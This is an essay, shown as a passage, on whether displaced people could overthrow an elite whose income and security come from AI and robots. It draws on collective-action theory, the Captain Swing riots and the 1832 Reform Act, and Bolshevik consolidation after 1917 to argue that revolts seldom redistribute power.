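# Mass revolt against an automated elite, and why revolutions rarely redistribute power

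## The question, and why shared anger does not by itself produce a revolt

An automated elite is a small ruling or owning group whose income, administration and protection come mainly from machines rather than other people's work. No such group has ever existed. Landlords have needed field hands, kings have needed tax collectors, and dictators have needed soldiers willing to fire on a crowd. But advances in artificial intelligence and robotics have made the idea a serious topic in political economy. They raise a new version of an old question, whether everyone else could still overthrow a few people who owned machines that did most of the work, policing and fighting.

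One answer is that people who lost their jobs to machines could and would revolt. They would be numerous, poor and angry, and they would have plenty of free time. The machines' owners would have to share the proceeds or lose everything, and they would probably share because they could see the revolt coming.

The other answer is gloomier and rests on two claims. The first is that revolt works only while rulers need people. The economist Noah Smith argued this about armed robots in 2014, and writers on the "intelligence curse" have since extended the argument to work and taxes. The second is that even successful revolts mostly just changed the rulers. *Understanding the timing and outcome of the Russian Revolution* (Dempster, Ekelund and Thornton, 2023) describes how the French Revolution seemed headed at first for democracy, religious toleration and a classless society, but ended with the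 Terror and Napoleon's wars. A person can accept either claim without the other, since an automated elite might be easy to topple and the victors might still take control of its machines.

### Which revolutions, and redistribution of what

A revolution is the overthrow of a government with mass participation and by irregular means. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024), a review of fifty years of research, describes a similar definition as simple and broad enough to cover both violent and peaceful cases. It excludes coups, in which a few insiders replace the ruler without mass participation. A social revolution also changes who owns property and who belongs to the upper classes. Nearly everyone accepts France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 as real revolutions. Scholars disagree about how many there have been, and the counts collected in the review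 for 1900 to 1980 range from nine to seventeen.

Some definitions of revolution would settle the dispute without any evidence. One, quoted by Courtois and colleagues, is the overthrow of the prevailing elite by a new elite. This makes it true by definition that revolutions hand power to new elites, whereas the broader definition leaves that claim to be tested against evidence.

Redistribution of power means a lasting increase in how far ordinary people can control or remove their rulers. It differs from redistribution of income or land, and either can happen without the other. A dictator can break up large estates and still be impossible to remove, for example, and a country can win free elections while the same families keep the land. The distinction matters more than usual here because an automated elite could afford to be generous. It could give every citizen free housing and a monthly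 payment, which would redistribute a great deal of wealth but no power if the elite could stop the payment whenever it liked.

### What a population can withhold

Leverage is anything rulers need that the population can withhold or threaten. There are roughly five kinds: labour, taxes, military service, votes and public order.

Labour is the most familiar source of leverage. In Russia in 1905, a general strike paralysed the country and forced Tsar Nicholas II to concede a set of reforms, though Dempster and colleagues note that he never fully accepted them. A strike hurts because it stops work that would continue if machines did it. Taxes also give people leverage, because a government that relies on taxing the wages and purchases of millions needs them to earn, spend and more or less comply. A government that could collect the same sum from a handful of firms running machines would not need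 this. It would resemble a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil sales rather than on taxing its people.

People also have leverage as soldiers and police, because they can refuse orders or change sides, which political scientists call defection. Beck, in *Revolutions*, a survey of the field, points to Egypt and Tunisia in 2011, where regimes fell once their own forces would not repress the protesters. A drone that obeys whoever holds the codes cannot refuse, though its technicians might. Losing this leverage would probably change the most, because the other kinds are much weaker against a force that reliably shoots. Before El Salvador's civil war, workers on a giant cotton and cattle estate called the Hacienda California struck for higher wages. Wood (2003), in *Insurgent Collective Action and Civil War in El Salvador*, reports that National Guard troops living on the farm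 responded with growing violence. The owners still needed the workers' labour, but this did little to help the strikers.

A vote removes a government only if the losers leave office. They leave partly because staying could bring strikes, unpaid taxes and an army that will not back them. Automation does not directly affect the right to vote, but if it weakens these threats, a government that loses an election has less reason to leave.

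People's power to disrupt public order would probably last longest. Crowds can block roads, occupy buildings and break things, and data centres and power lines are large, fixed and hard to hide. The effectiveness of a sabotage threat would depend on how well machines could guard this infrastructure.

With or without automation, all of this leverage depends on a great many people acting at about the same time, because a person who strikes alone just loses their wages. Coordinating that many people is harder than it looks.

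### Why each person stays at home

Each person gains from a successful revolt whether or not they join, but only those who join bear the risk, so too few may join. This is the collective-action problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's observation that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson later developed the idea into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). His theory undermines Karl Marx's expectation that workers with a common interest in revolution would make one, because a particular worker may not gain by acting even if workers as a group would gain. Predictions that people displaced by machines would rise up can overlook the same problem.

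Gordon Tullock, also an economist, applied the logic to revolt in *The paradox of revolution* (1971). In the simplified version that Courtois and colleagues set out, a person deciding whether to join considers three situations. The rebels may be strong enough to win anyway. The regime may be strong enough to win anyway. Or the two sides may be so evenly matched that one more rebel settles it. Joining changes the result only when the sides are matched, so the net gain from joining is:

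(chance of tipping the outcome × value of the new regime) − expected cost of joining

The personal risk of joining a revolt can far outweigh the expected benefit, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a woman thinks life under a new government would be worth $100,000 to her, and that her presence has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, which is generous for a country of millions. Her expected gain from joining is one dollar. She also faces a 1 in 100 chance of prison, which she would count as a $50,000 loss. That is an expected cost of $500, so joining would leave her $499 worse off on average.

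Confidence in victory does not give her a reason to join. If she thinks the rebels have a 60 percent chance without her, staying at home is worth $60,000 and joining is worth $59,501. Greater optimism raises both figures equally. Misery gives her little more reason to join. If it doubled the value she places on a new government to $200,000, her presence would be worth two dollars. If anger at the regime affected her decision only by raising that value, she would have to value the regime's fall at more than $50 million before she joined.

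That result is central, and it holds under many changes to the model. Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, rebuilt the argument in a framework that also allows for people who protest simply to express themselves, and still found no consistent relation between how deprived a population is and how likely it is to revolt. Apolte therefore criticizes models built on a "revolution constraint", a minimum that rulers must leave to the majority to avoid revolt, because in his view they ignore the collective-action problem or define it away. The historical record is at least consistent with his finding. Skewed incomes, oppression and corruption were common in the twentieth century, as Dempster and colleagues point out, and most countries that had them had no revolution.

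A general who commands the palace guard, by contrast, might have a 1 in 10 chance of tipping the outcome. The same $100,000 then counts for $10,000 in his decision, before he adds the ministry he expects as a reward. Even if his expected punishment is ten times the woman's, he still expects to gain. Tullock concluded, in Apolte's summary, that a dictator has to fear the people around him and almost never the public, so coups are the rule, even when they come to be described as popular uprisings. By this reasoning, an elite that replaced its generals and ministers with machines would have removed its main danger and would have mostly its own members left to fear.

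Mass unemployment would reduce what people give up by rebelling. Courtois and colleagues mention research that partly explains the prominence of young people in revolts by their lack of access to jobs. In the example, though, people fear prison rather than the loss of a day's pay, so the effect would be limited.

In theory, selfish people can still produce a small rebellion. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, models a group of ten people in which any three can bring down the regime. Its fall is worth 1 to each of them, and each has a private cost of joining between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The model has one equilibrium in which nobody joins and another in which everyone whose cost is below about 0.28 joins. In the second, each person has about a 0.28 chance of being decisive, because that is the probability that exactly two of the other nine join, so nobody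 has a reason to change their decision. That revolt succeeds about 57 percent of the time. Lohmann thinks a crowd of hundreds of thousands is harder for the theory to explain, because hardly anyone in it can expect to be decisive.

### Rewards, organisations and neighbours

Such crowds do sometimes form, so something must lead people to take part. Olson suggested selective incentives, which are private rewards only for those who take part or penalties only for those who do not. The woman in the example would not join for a government twice as good, but she would for a promise of $850 if the rebels win.

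Samuel Popkin's study of Vietnam, *The Rational Peasant* (1979), is the classic application, and Courtois and colleagues retell it at length. Peasants in two central provinces rose against French rule in 1930 and 1931. A worse famine had killed thirty thousand people in the same area around the turn of the century without widespread protest, so the usual explanation, tax and famine, cannot account for the revolt. Popkin argued that the peasants rose in 1930 because the area by then had more than three hundred Communists who could organise. The Communists and the religious movements that competed with them offered members practical help, such as lower rent or someone to represent them in court against a landlord.

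The theory of selective incentives does not explain the three hundred Communists, because somebody has to found the organisation before it has anything to hand out, and the founders bear the burden alone. Courtois and colleagues call this the first-mover paradox and find that many studies assume it away. The theory also risks being circular, as the political theorist Brian Barry pointed out in 1970. If every motive for joining counts as a selective incentive, including a sense of duty or a taste for adventure, the theory can account for anyone's decision to join just by relabelling their motive. Lichbach's *What Makes Rational Peasants Revolutionary?* (1994) found selective incentives throughout the history of peasant struggles, but concluded that they are counterproductive on their own and need to be combined with an ideology.

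Rewards are only one kind of solution. Lichbach's *Rethinking Rationality and Rebellion* (1994) counts about two dozen solutions and sorts them into four groups. Market solutions, such as rewards, change the costs and benefits. Community solutions rest on shared beliefs, contract solutions on mutual agreements, and hierarchy solutions on authority.

One example of a contract is the "round robin" that sailors used when planning a mutiny in the age of sail. They signed their names in a circle so that a captain who found the paper could not tell who had signed first, which directly addresses the first-mover paradox. The known cases involve crews of about twenty, according to Courtois and colleagues.

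In a close community, neighbours can serve the purpose that the paper served at sea, because they see who takes part and can make life unpleasant for anyone who does not. Wood credits this argument to Michael Taylor. Her example of how much strong local networks can support is the civil rights movement in the American South, which drew on Black churches and colleges. But the community has to exist already. In El Salvador, migration and the concentration of land had broken up the traditional villages long before the rebellion, and Wood found little sign of networks strong enough to force anyone into such danger. People who lost their jobs to machines might be in a similar position, since they would lose their workmates too.

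Lichbach concludes that the rebel's dilemma must be relatively easy to solve, because the list of available solutions is so long. The interesting part is then the contest between dissidents who try to put a solution in place and regimes that try to stop them. That seems right as far as it goes. It also means that if revolts are rare, regimes must be rather good at stopping them, and machines can watch people cheaply.

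### The value of taking part

El Salvador is the hardest case for the view that people rebel for the rewards. The best estimate Wood cites is that the civil war of the 1980s and early 1990s killed between 80,000 and 94,000 people in a country of five million. A United Nations-sponsored commission attributed more than 85 percent of the serious acts of violence it analysed to state agents or people acting under their direction. Despite this danger, poor rural people, or campesinos, supported the guerrillas of the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN). Wood interviewed them in several districts during the war and just after.

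From about 1984, campesinos in the contested areas could farm abandoned land whether or not they supported the rebels. According to Wood's chapter *Campesino Accounts of Insurgent Participation* (2003), they only had to refrain from informing on the guerrillas and make an occasional contribution, much as they did for passing government troops. About two-thirds did no more than this. The rest helped the rebels at the risk of torture and death, although their neighbours got the same benefits without doing so.

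When Wood asked why, they talked about justice and dignity, and the wish "that we not be seen as slaves". Wood's *A Model of High-Risk Collective Action by Subordinate Social Actors* (2003), the book's appendix, separates two motives. Defiance has value in itself, whether or not the revolt succeeds. Pleasure in agency, the satisfaction of having acted effectively, comes only to people who took part in something that worked. In the sum above, the benefit of defiance is not multiplied by 1 in 100,000. It only needs to be worth $500 to the woman, and for some people it plainly is. Those people will join regardless of what others do. For others, Wood writes, joining made sense only if enough people joined with them. Threshold models start from that difference. Their best-known application is East Germany in 1989, where many people had hidden their dislike of the regime (preference falsification)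 until the crowds grew.

Rebels still weigh the risks. Wood quotes the journal of a young white Northerner who was deciding whether to join the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Three of about two hundred volunteers were already dead. He considered the county, the type of work and his own common sense, and estimated his chance of being killed at 2 percent.

Barry's complaint applies to defiance as much as to money, since a theorist can always claim that a rebel felt enough of it to act. Relying on memory is also a problem. Lohmann objected to a survey of Leipzig residents because they answered after they had won, and some of Wood's informants were likewise looking back after gaining land and freedom. The free land is better evidence than the interviews because it shows what people did when they had an easier option. The evidence still does not explain why some campesinos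 supported the revolt and others did not. Wood found that class differences did not separate the two groups, and a taste for defiance does little to explain why only some neighbours have it.

The rebels never overthrew the government, so by the definition above El Salvador had no revolution, but some land and power still changed hands. Under the peace agreement of 1992, some of the people who had occupied the Hacienda California gained title to part of it, and the FMLN became a legal party. Its candidates won the local elections in the nearby town of Jiquilisco in 1997 and 2000.

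### Four questions for any revolt

Revolts vary enormously, but anyone comparing them can ask the same four things about each.

- What leverage did the population have, and how badly did its rulers need what it could withhold?
- How did people coordinate, when each of them had good reason to stay at home?
- What did the security forces do? Beck finds that successful challengers tend to be broad coalitions with members of the elite among them, and that one path to victory opens when a regime's own forces refuse to act.
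- Who held power afterwards, and could ordinary people get rid of them?

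## England from 1811 to 1832: revolts against machines, and a concession on the vote

English textile workers known as Luddites broke labour-saving machines between 1811 and 1816, and farm labourers did the same in the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830 and 1831. In 1832 Parliament extended the right to vote, reforming election rules that had hardly changed for almost two hundred years. Some economists think the farm labourers' revolt helped to bring this about. If so, labourers who had lost work to machines frightened the ruling class into sharing power with other people, but did not gain the vote themselves.

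### Stocking frames and threshing machines

The Luddite attacks began around Nottingham, where stocking knitters smashed frames that employers used to make cheap goods with cheap labour. In Yorkshire skilled cloth finishers broke shearing frames, and in Lancashire weavers attacked power looms. They went out at night in small bands, swore each other to secrecy and signed their threats with the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. The government sent about 12,000 troops into the affected counties, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813.

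The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830, and their main target was the threshing machine. Labourers had always threshed by hand, beating the grain from its husk with a wooden flail, and this work could provide half of their winter earnings. A horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, count more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, the largest wave of unrest in English history. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. They also burned farmhouses and haystacks, extorted money and food, and, according to a summary quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019), drove out the officials who ran poor relief.

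These labourers had little ordinary leverage, because they had no vote and a farmer with a machine hardly needed them before spring. But they could threaten property, which stood in open fields and burned easily.

No union or party organised the riots. Captain Swing, whose name appeared on the threatening letters, did not exist, and the few known writers included a weaver and a man who looked after horses at an inn. The invented captain hid whoever had gone first, as the sailors' circle of signatures had. Much of the unrest spread by imitation. *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) describes how the riots travelled along the main roads from the Kent village of Sevenoaks, as labourers who were ready to revolt saw or heard that others had already done so. Former soldiers may have helped, since Caprettini and Voth find more unrest in parishes that seem to have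 sent more men to fight Napoleon.

The riots overwhelmed the local militia, so the government sent in the army, and the soldiers obeyed. The Whigs, one of the two main factions in Parliament, had taken office during the revolt, and the opposition Tories tacitly supported them in crushing it. The courts passed 252 death sentences, but the authorities hanged nineteen people and transported nearly 500 to the Australian colonies.

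### How far the machines were to blame

The harvest had been poor and wages were low in 1830, so labourers may have revolted for those reasons and smashed threshing machines only because they were within reach. Caprettini and Voth tried to separate the causes. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for the words "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements, either for farms that had one or from makers who listed their customers. They added machines mentioned in agricultural surveys, then compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes where they found no machine and 26.1 percent where they found at least one.

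That comparison could understate the machines' effect if farmers who expected trouble decided against buying one, or overstate it if parishes with machines were restless for some other reason. Caprettini and Voth addressed this by comparing parishes with different soils. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and farmers grew less of it on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes entirely on clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no clay, because of geology rather than the labourers' mood. They also had less than half as many riots. Before 1830 there was no such difference in unrest, and clay parishes were similar to others in poor relief, population density and the share of land under grain. The machines therefore caused riots, provided that the soil affected riots only through the machines.

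The size of the effect is less certain. The soil method gives 6.4 to 6.6 extra riots for each recorded machine, compared with an average of 0.3 riots per parish. But most machines left no record, so each recorded machine stands for several. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had ever had an advertisement that mentioned one. If the recording rate was about one in nine everywhere, the estimate falls to roughly 0.7 extra riots per actual machine, which is still large.

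The link between threshing machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town as in the remoter half, presumably because a labourer who lost his winter work could move. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, on which poor families used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive, since the soil method works poorly on half the sample. Voth told the American Economic Association that the revolt was like a wildfire, in that someone will always throw a match and the question is why the forest was dry. By that reasoning, automation that left displaced workers with nowhere to move to would produce more unrest than threshing machines did.

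### Why rulers might share power

The army had beaten the rioters, but Parliament still changed the constitution within two years. In the best-known explanation of such concessions, *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that a ruling group extends the vote to avoid losing everything.

The argument starts from the revolution constraint. Acemoglu (2024), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, derives a simple version. Suppose the elite receives a share θ of all income. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys a share μ of the economy for good, and the majority divides whatever is left. Without a revolt the majority has 1 − θ of the original income. After a revolt it has 1 − μ. It gains by revolting when

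1 − μ > 1 − θ, which is the same as θ > μ

Suppose a country of 100 families produces £10,000 a year and the ten richest families receive £6,000 of it, so θ is 0.6. The other ninety share £4,000, or about £44 each. If a revolt would destroy 30 percent of the economy, the ninety would split the remaining £7,000, get about £78 each, and gain by revolting. If it would destroy 70 percent, they would get about £33 each and be better off not revolting. They would break even if it destroyed 60 percent, the same share of the economy that the rich were taking.

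This calculation assumes that a revolt would succeed. On that assumption, an automated elite that took 95 percent of income would be in great danger, because rebels would gain from almost any revolt short of total destruction. But armed machines would mainly make a revolt more likely to fail.

It also treats ninety families as if they were one, a step Apolte objects to. Acemoglu and Robinson justify it by saying that the rebels could deny the proceeds to anyone who stayed at home. That rule is one of Olson's selective incentives, and it requires an organisation that people trust to apply it after the victory, which the Swing labourers did not have.

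Suppose, though, that the ninety families can act together only in some years, perhaps one in ten, when a bad harvest or a revolution abroad makes it possible. In such a year the rich could offer them £3,000, which would raise each family's income to £78, as much as a revolt would. The families should refuse, because next year they will probably be disorganised again and the rich will have no reason to pay. Their income would average about £48 in later years, compared with £78 every year after a revolt. Even if the rich handed over their entire £6,000 now and in every future crisis, by the third year the families could expect to have received less in total than after a revolt. This is the commitment problem. A promise made under threat is not credible if the promiser can break it once the threat has passed.

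The vote gets around the problem because it lets the majority set taxes every year, even after the crowd has gone home. If a government that the ninety elected took £3,200 from the rich every year, each family would have £80, slightly more than a revolt would bring, and the rich would keep £2,800 instead of nothing.

All this depends on nobody being able to take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can, arguing that it is hard to exclude people again once parties have formed. Their own history of France casts doubt on that assumption. French men won universal suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the following year.

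Oddly, the model implies that a population able to threaten its rulers nearly every year would be less likely to get the vote, because the rulers would have to keep paying and people could believe their promises. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state under Bismarck decades before it got real democracy.

Rulers can also use force. In a fuller version of the model, Acemoglu lets them weigh the cost of repression against the cost of concessions. Greater inequality makes them more willing to pay for repression, because a poor majority with the vote would tax them more heavily. Democracy therefore emerges only at moderate levels of inequality. In a fairly equal country nobody threatens a revolt, and in a very unequal one the rich prefer repression to concessions. An extremely rich elite with cheap machines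 to police everyone else would have a lot to lose from concessions and could repress at little cost.

### Whether the riots won the vote

Earl Grey, the Whig prime minister, told the House of Lords in November 1830 that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". This fits the model, but a reformer would probably have told nervous lords the same thing whatever his motives. Aidt and Franck looked for better evidence in the general election of April to June 1831, which was practically a referendum on Grey's reform bill. The Whigs and a few Radicals supported the bill, and nearly all Tories opposed it. At most 3 percent of the English population could vote, and the typical constituency was a small market town surrounded by farmland. Only some of these voters had seen the revolt at close range.

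Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the count with the share of seats that Whigs and Radicals won there, allowing for how the constituency had voted in 1826. Each extra riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in that share. The average Whig and Radical share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831, and they estimate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 percent. Aidt and Franck call that about half of the rise, though it is closer to two-fifths.

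Riots might have clustered in places that were turning Whig anyway, so Aidt and Franck used the way the revolt had spread. Constituencies many days' walk from Sevenoaks had fewer riots, whatever their politics. Estimates based on walking distance were about five times as large, enough to explain the whole Whig gain. Places near Sevenoaks are also near London, so Aidt and Franck adjusted for links to London. They also checked the 1830 results, from before the revolt had spread, and found no clear relation to either nearby riots or distance from Sevenoaks. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no clear difference in 1831 either, so voters seem to have reacted to riots close to them. But when Aidt and Franck also allowed for latitude and longitude, distance from Sevenoaks no longer predicted riots well. It seems fairly certain that the riots helped the Whigs, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

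Historians have other explanations for the Whig victory. Administrative reforms may have lost the Tories some of the seats that the government used to control. Campaigns against slavery and for Catholic rights may have taught people to organise. Some voters may have rewarded the Whigs for putting the riots down. Aidt and Franck tested each of these explanations and still found an effect of nearby riots. Their evidence included the petitions each place had sent to Parliament and the harshness of the sentences on local rioters.

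Party interest and peaceful persuasion are harder to dismiss, because both were present before the election. The Whig leaders had wanted limited reform for years, partly from conviction and partly because they expected newly enfranchised property owners to support them. Their bill also had to get through the old House of Commons first, and on 22 March 1831 it passed there by 302 votes to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, a separate study of that vote, Aidt and Franck found that petitions and public meetings swayed members of Parliament more than violence did. Self-interest also mattered, especially for members from counties that stood to gain seats. Riots in towns had some influence, but the rural Swing riots had none.

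The same two economists found that the Swing riots influenced voters but not members of Parliament. Both findings could be right, because most members did not live in the places they represented. Members who had only read about the fires may have worried less than voters whose neighbours' barns had burned down.

The bill could still have failed after the election. The Lords rejected it in the autumn of 1831, Grey resigned in May 1832, and riots broke out in the industrial towns, apparently with some support from middle-class reform organisations. King William IV then promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill if necessary. The Tory lords gave way to keep their majority, and the bill became law on 7 June. Aidt and Franck think Parliament would eventually have reformed itself without the threat of revolution, but not in 1832. They do not claim that the threat explains why the Whigs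 wanted reform.

### Who got the vote, and what happened to the machines

The Reform Act gave the vote to male borough householders whose property was worth at least £10 a year and to county tenants who paid £50 in rent. It also moved seats from nearly empty "rotten boroughs" to the growing industrial cities. The electorate rose from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent. The new voters included tenant farmers, whose threshing machines the rioters had smashed, but not the labourers.

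This fits the model poorly, because in the model the vote prevents a revolt by giving the poor a majority. Acemoglu and Robinson note that extending it to a smaller group would have no value as a commitment, and an Act that left out about 95 percent of the population could not promise farm labourers anything. Aidt and Franck give a more plausible account of the voters' motives. Voters feared that discontented people of the middle and upper classes would use the rural revolt to start a revolution, and they expected a limited reform to satisfy those people and leave the labourers without leaders. On this account, the Act won over a possible counter-elite, educated or well-connected people who might have led the opposition. Two years later the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher.

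Power eventually spread further. The Reform Act of 1867 made workers the majority in urban constituencies, and many farm labourers got the vote in 1884, more than fifty years after the riots. Schooling became free in 1891, and taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. Most of the rioters probably died before much of this happened.

People who had the vote could still have little say, because until the secret ballot arrived in 1872 a landlord could find out how his tenants had voted. Acemoglu's slides include a model of the general problem, in which a small landed elite responds to democracy by spending more on political influence. In the simplest case, it spends just enough to keep its chance of getting its way unchanged. His example is the American South after the Civil War, where Black people gained the vote but low wages and repression persisted.

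The Luddites did not stop the textile machines, but the Swing rioters may have had more success. The 2017 working-paper version of Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* reported that the adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in areas with riots. This finding calls for some caution because the published article omits it, and machines eventually replaced the flail across England. Even so, a few more decades of winter work would have been worth more to a farm labourer than anything in the Reform Act.

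## Russia after 1917 and China after 1949: a new ruling party, and the return of old families

The English ruling class gave up a little power in 1832 and kept its estates, but the ruling classes of Russia and China lost almost everything after 1917 and 1949, often including their lives. A single party then took over each country, and ordinary people had no way to remove it, even though these two revolutions should have been the most likely to hand them power. The Soviet party ruled for 74 years, and the Chinese party still rules.

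Both revolutions made incomes much more equal for a few decades. But by 2015 the highest-earning tenth of Russians received about the same share of income as under the tsars, and by 2010 the grandchildren of China's dispossessed landlords were earning more than their neighbours.

### From elected councils to one party

In March 1917 Russia was doing badly in a war against Germany, and the people of Petrograd, the Russian capital, had a great deal of leverage because the war effort needed their labour and the soldiers guarding the city were mostly conscripts from ordinary families. On 8 March women from the textile mills walked out over bread shortages and called on men in nearby metalworks to join them. Nobody had planned a revolution, but workers who shared a factory and a street could see how many others were marching, and within three days a general strike had shut the city. On 11 March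 soldiers obeyed orders to shoot demonstrators, but the next day regiment after regiment mutinied, and on 15 March Nicholas II abdicated.

Liberal politicians formed a Provisional Government, but it had to share power with the soviets, councils of deputies whom workers and soldiers elected and could recall. Workers also elected factory committees, which fought dismissals and increasingly supervised managers. Soldiers elected committees that controlled their units' weapons. For a few months, ordinary Russians had about as much power over the people who gave them orders as any population has ever had. They used it in the autumn, when the deputies of the Petrograd soviet replaced its moderate socialist leaders with Bolsheviks, members of Vladimir Lenin's Marxist party.

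On 7 November the Bolsheviks overthrew the Provisional Government in the name of the soviets. Their first decrees extended popular control. One approved the peasants' seizure of the great estates, and another let factory committees inspect company accounts and give employers binding instructions. Over the next five years the party took nearly all of this control for itself.

In November 1917, Russians elected a Constituent Assembly to write a constitution. The Socialist Revolutionaries, whose support came mainly from peasants, won about 40 percent of the vote and the Bolsheviks about a quarter. The Assembly met on 18 January 1918, after soldiers had fired on a march in its support. It rejected the Bolshevik programme, the Bolsheviks walked out, and before dawn the guards told the remaining deputies to go home. The deputies never met there again. By then the Bolshevik-led government had already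 closed hostile newspapers and founded a political police force, the Cheka.

Elections to the soviets stayed competitive a little longer. In the spring of 1918 rival socialists won in many towns, and the Bolsheviks dissolved several of those soviets. In June they expelled the main rival parties from the soviets' national executive. In July their last partners, a breakaway group of Socialist Revolutionaries, rose against them and lost.

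Meanwhile, a full-scale civil war had started in May. The Bolsheviks' main opponents were the White armies, which had British, French, Japanese and American support. The Bolsheviks conscripted a Red Army of about five million, recruited tens of thousands of former tsarist officers to run it, and sent political commissars to watch the officers. Armed detachments took grain from the peasants to feed the towns. In the factories, the government gradually replaced committees with single managers.

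By the end of 1920 the Whites had lost. A few months later Petrograd's workers went on strike again, and sailors rebelled at the nearby naval base of Kronstadt. The sailors had been among the Bolsheviks' strongest supporters in 1917. They demanded new elections to the soviets by secret ballot, and free speech for workers, peasants and socialist parties, which was roughly what they thought they had fought for. Some Red Army units refused to attack them, but others crossed the ice and took the base on 18 March 1921. That month a party congress banned organised factions within the party, so even Bolsheviks could no longer campaign together against their leaders.

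The last step was control of jobs. Joseph Stalin became the party's general secretary in 1922, and his office filled thousands of posts around the country. It drew up lists of positions that needed the party's approval, a system that Russians came to call the nomenklatura. This let the leadership choose its own electorate. The central office appointed local party secretaries, who influenced which delegates went to the party congress. Secretaries who wanted to keep their jobs sent delegates who would support Stalin, and the congress elected the committee that oversaw the central office.

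### Organisation, state-building or war

The sociologist Robert Michels had predicted something like this before the First World War. In *Political Parties* (1911) he studied socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, because he reasoned that a party that wanted democracy for everyone ought to practise it internally. He found that a small group of officials ran them. Thousands of members could not meet to decide everything, so they chose people to do it for them. These people learned about law and finance, ran the party's newspapers and looked after its funds, until the members could hardly manage without them. Most members were busy and seldom came to meetings. A metalworker who had become a salaried official had little wish to go back to the lathe, so he began to put the organisation, and his place in it, ahead of its aims. Michels concluded that a few people end up running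 every large organisation, however democratic its aims, and called this the iron law of oligarchy.

At least one large organisation avoided the iron law of oligarchy for decades. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union in which two permanent parties competed for office and sitting leaders often lost. Printers had good wages and some standing, so a defeated official could return to his trade without disaster. They also had their own clubs and strong local branches, where an opposition could organise. The union's case suggests that oligarchy is a tendency that depends on conditions, including how much leaders lose when they leave office, and a Bolshevik leader in 1921 had much more to lose than a printer did.

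Michels also tended to equate having leaders with being unable to remove them. A few people run almost every party in every democracy, but voters can still vote the whole party out of office. His evidence is mostly about what happens inside organisations, so it cannot show that a population will lose control of its government.

In Russia, the tendency Michels described appeared almost at once. Within weeks the Petrograd soviet had about 3,000 deputies, too many to debate anything, and party intellectuals on its executive committee made most of the decisions. But the deputies could still replace those leaders, and did. They lost that ability because armed men closed the Constituent Assembly and dissolved soviets, which had little to do with the busy members and expert officials in Michels's explanation. His iron law fits the 1920s much better, because the Bolsheviks had by then eliminated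 their competitors, and officials who controlled appointments could make themselves almost impossible to remove.

The sociologist Theda Skocpol gave a different explanation in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), which compares France, Russia and China. In all three, she argued, the old state broke down under pressure from stronger foreign rivals while peasants revolted against landlords. Groups competing for power then had to rebuild the army and administration while fighting each other, and those that did it best won. The winners could demand more of the population than the old rulers had, because the landed classes that had obstructed the state were gone. The revolutions therefore produced larger and more centralised states than those they destroyed.

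This explains much of the Russian sequence, including why a revolutionary party hired the tsar's officers and put bosses back in charge of the factories. It does not explain why the party had to rule alone, since a strong state can hold elections and banning factions does not make its army larger.

The Bolsheviks issued the press decree, created the Cheka and closed the Constituent Assembly before the civil war had grown beyond scattered fighting, and they banned factions within the party after the White armies had lost. This timing weakens the argument, often made by their defenders, that the war was to blame for these measures. The party still had reason to be afraid in 1921, when it faced peasant revolts as well as the Kronstadt rebellion, but by then it mainly feared the people it governed.

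Each explanation seems to account for a different stage. The Bolsheviks chose to rule alone before circumstances forced them to. The civil war then gave them an army and a police force strong enough to do it, largely for the reasons Skocpol gives, and control of appointments turned the party into the closed oligarchy that Michels had described. If that is right, the outcome was still avoidable in March 1917 but became very hard to reverse after January 1918, when nobody outside the party had both a legal claim to govern and the force to back it.

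### Why revolutionary dictatorships last

The new rulers then proved unusually hard to remove. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Levitsky and Way (2022) identified twenty regimes, out of 355 autocracies since 1900, that came from a violent social revolution led from outside the state. Of these, 71 percent lasted thirty years or more, compared with 19 percent of other autocracies. If the risk were the same every year, a revolutionary regime would have had about a 1.1 percent chance of collapsing each year, and other autocracies about 5.4 percent. The difference remained after they allowed for economic development, growth, oil wealth and the type of regime.

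The 71 percent figure is a little too high because the data set behind the comparison omits regimes that fell before the end of their first calendar year. The list of twenty includes two revolutionary governments that survived only a few months, in Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, and including them in the calculation lowers the figure to about 64 percent. Many other dictatorships also collapse within months, so their figure would presumably fall too. The gap is therefore probably real, though twenty cases is a small sample.

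The comparison also cannot show that revolutions lead to dictatorship, because it includes only autocracies and so leaves out any revolution that produced a democracy. Levitsky and Way argue, however, that social revolutions rule out democracy at first, because seizing property or abolishing a class takes more coercion than a liberal democracy can use.

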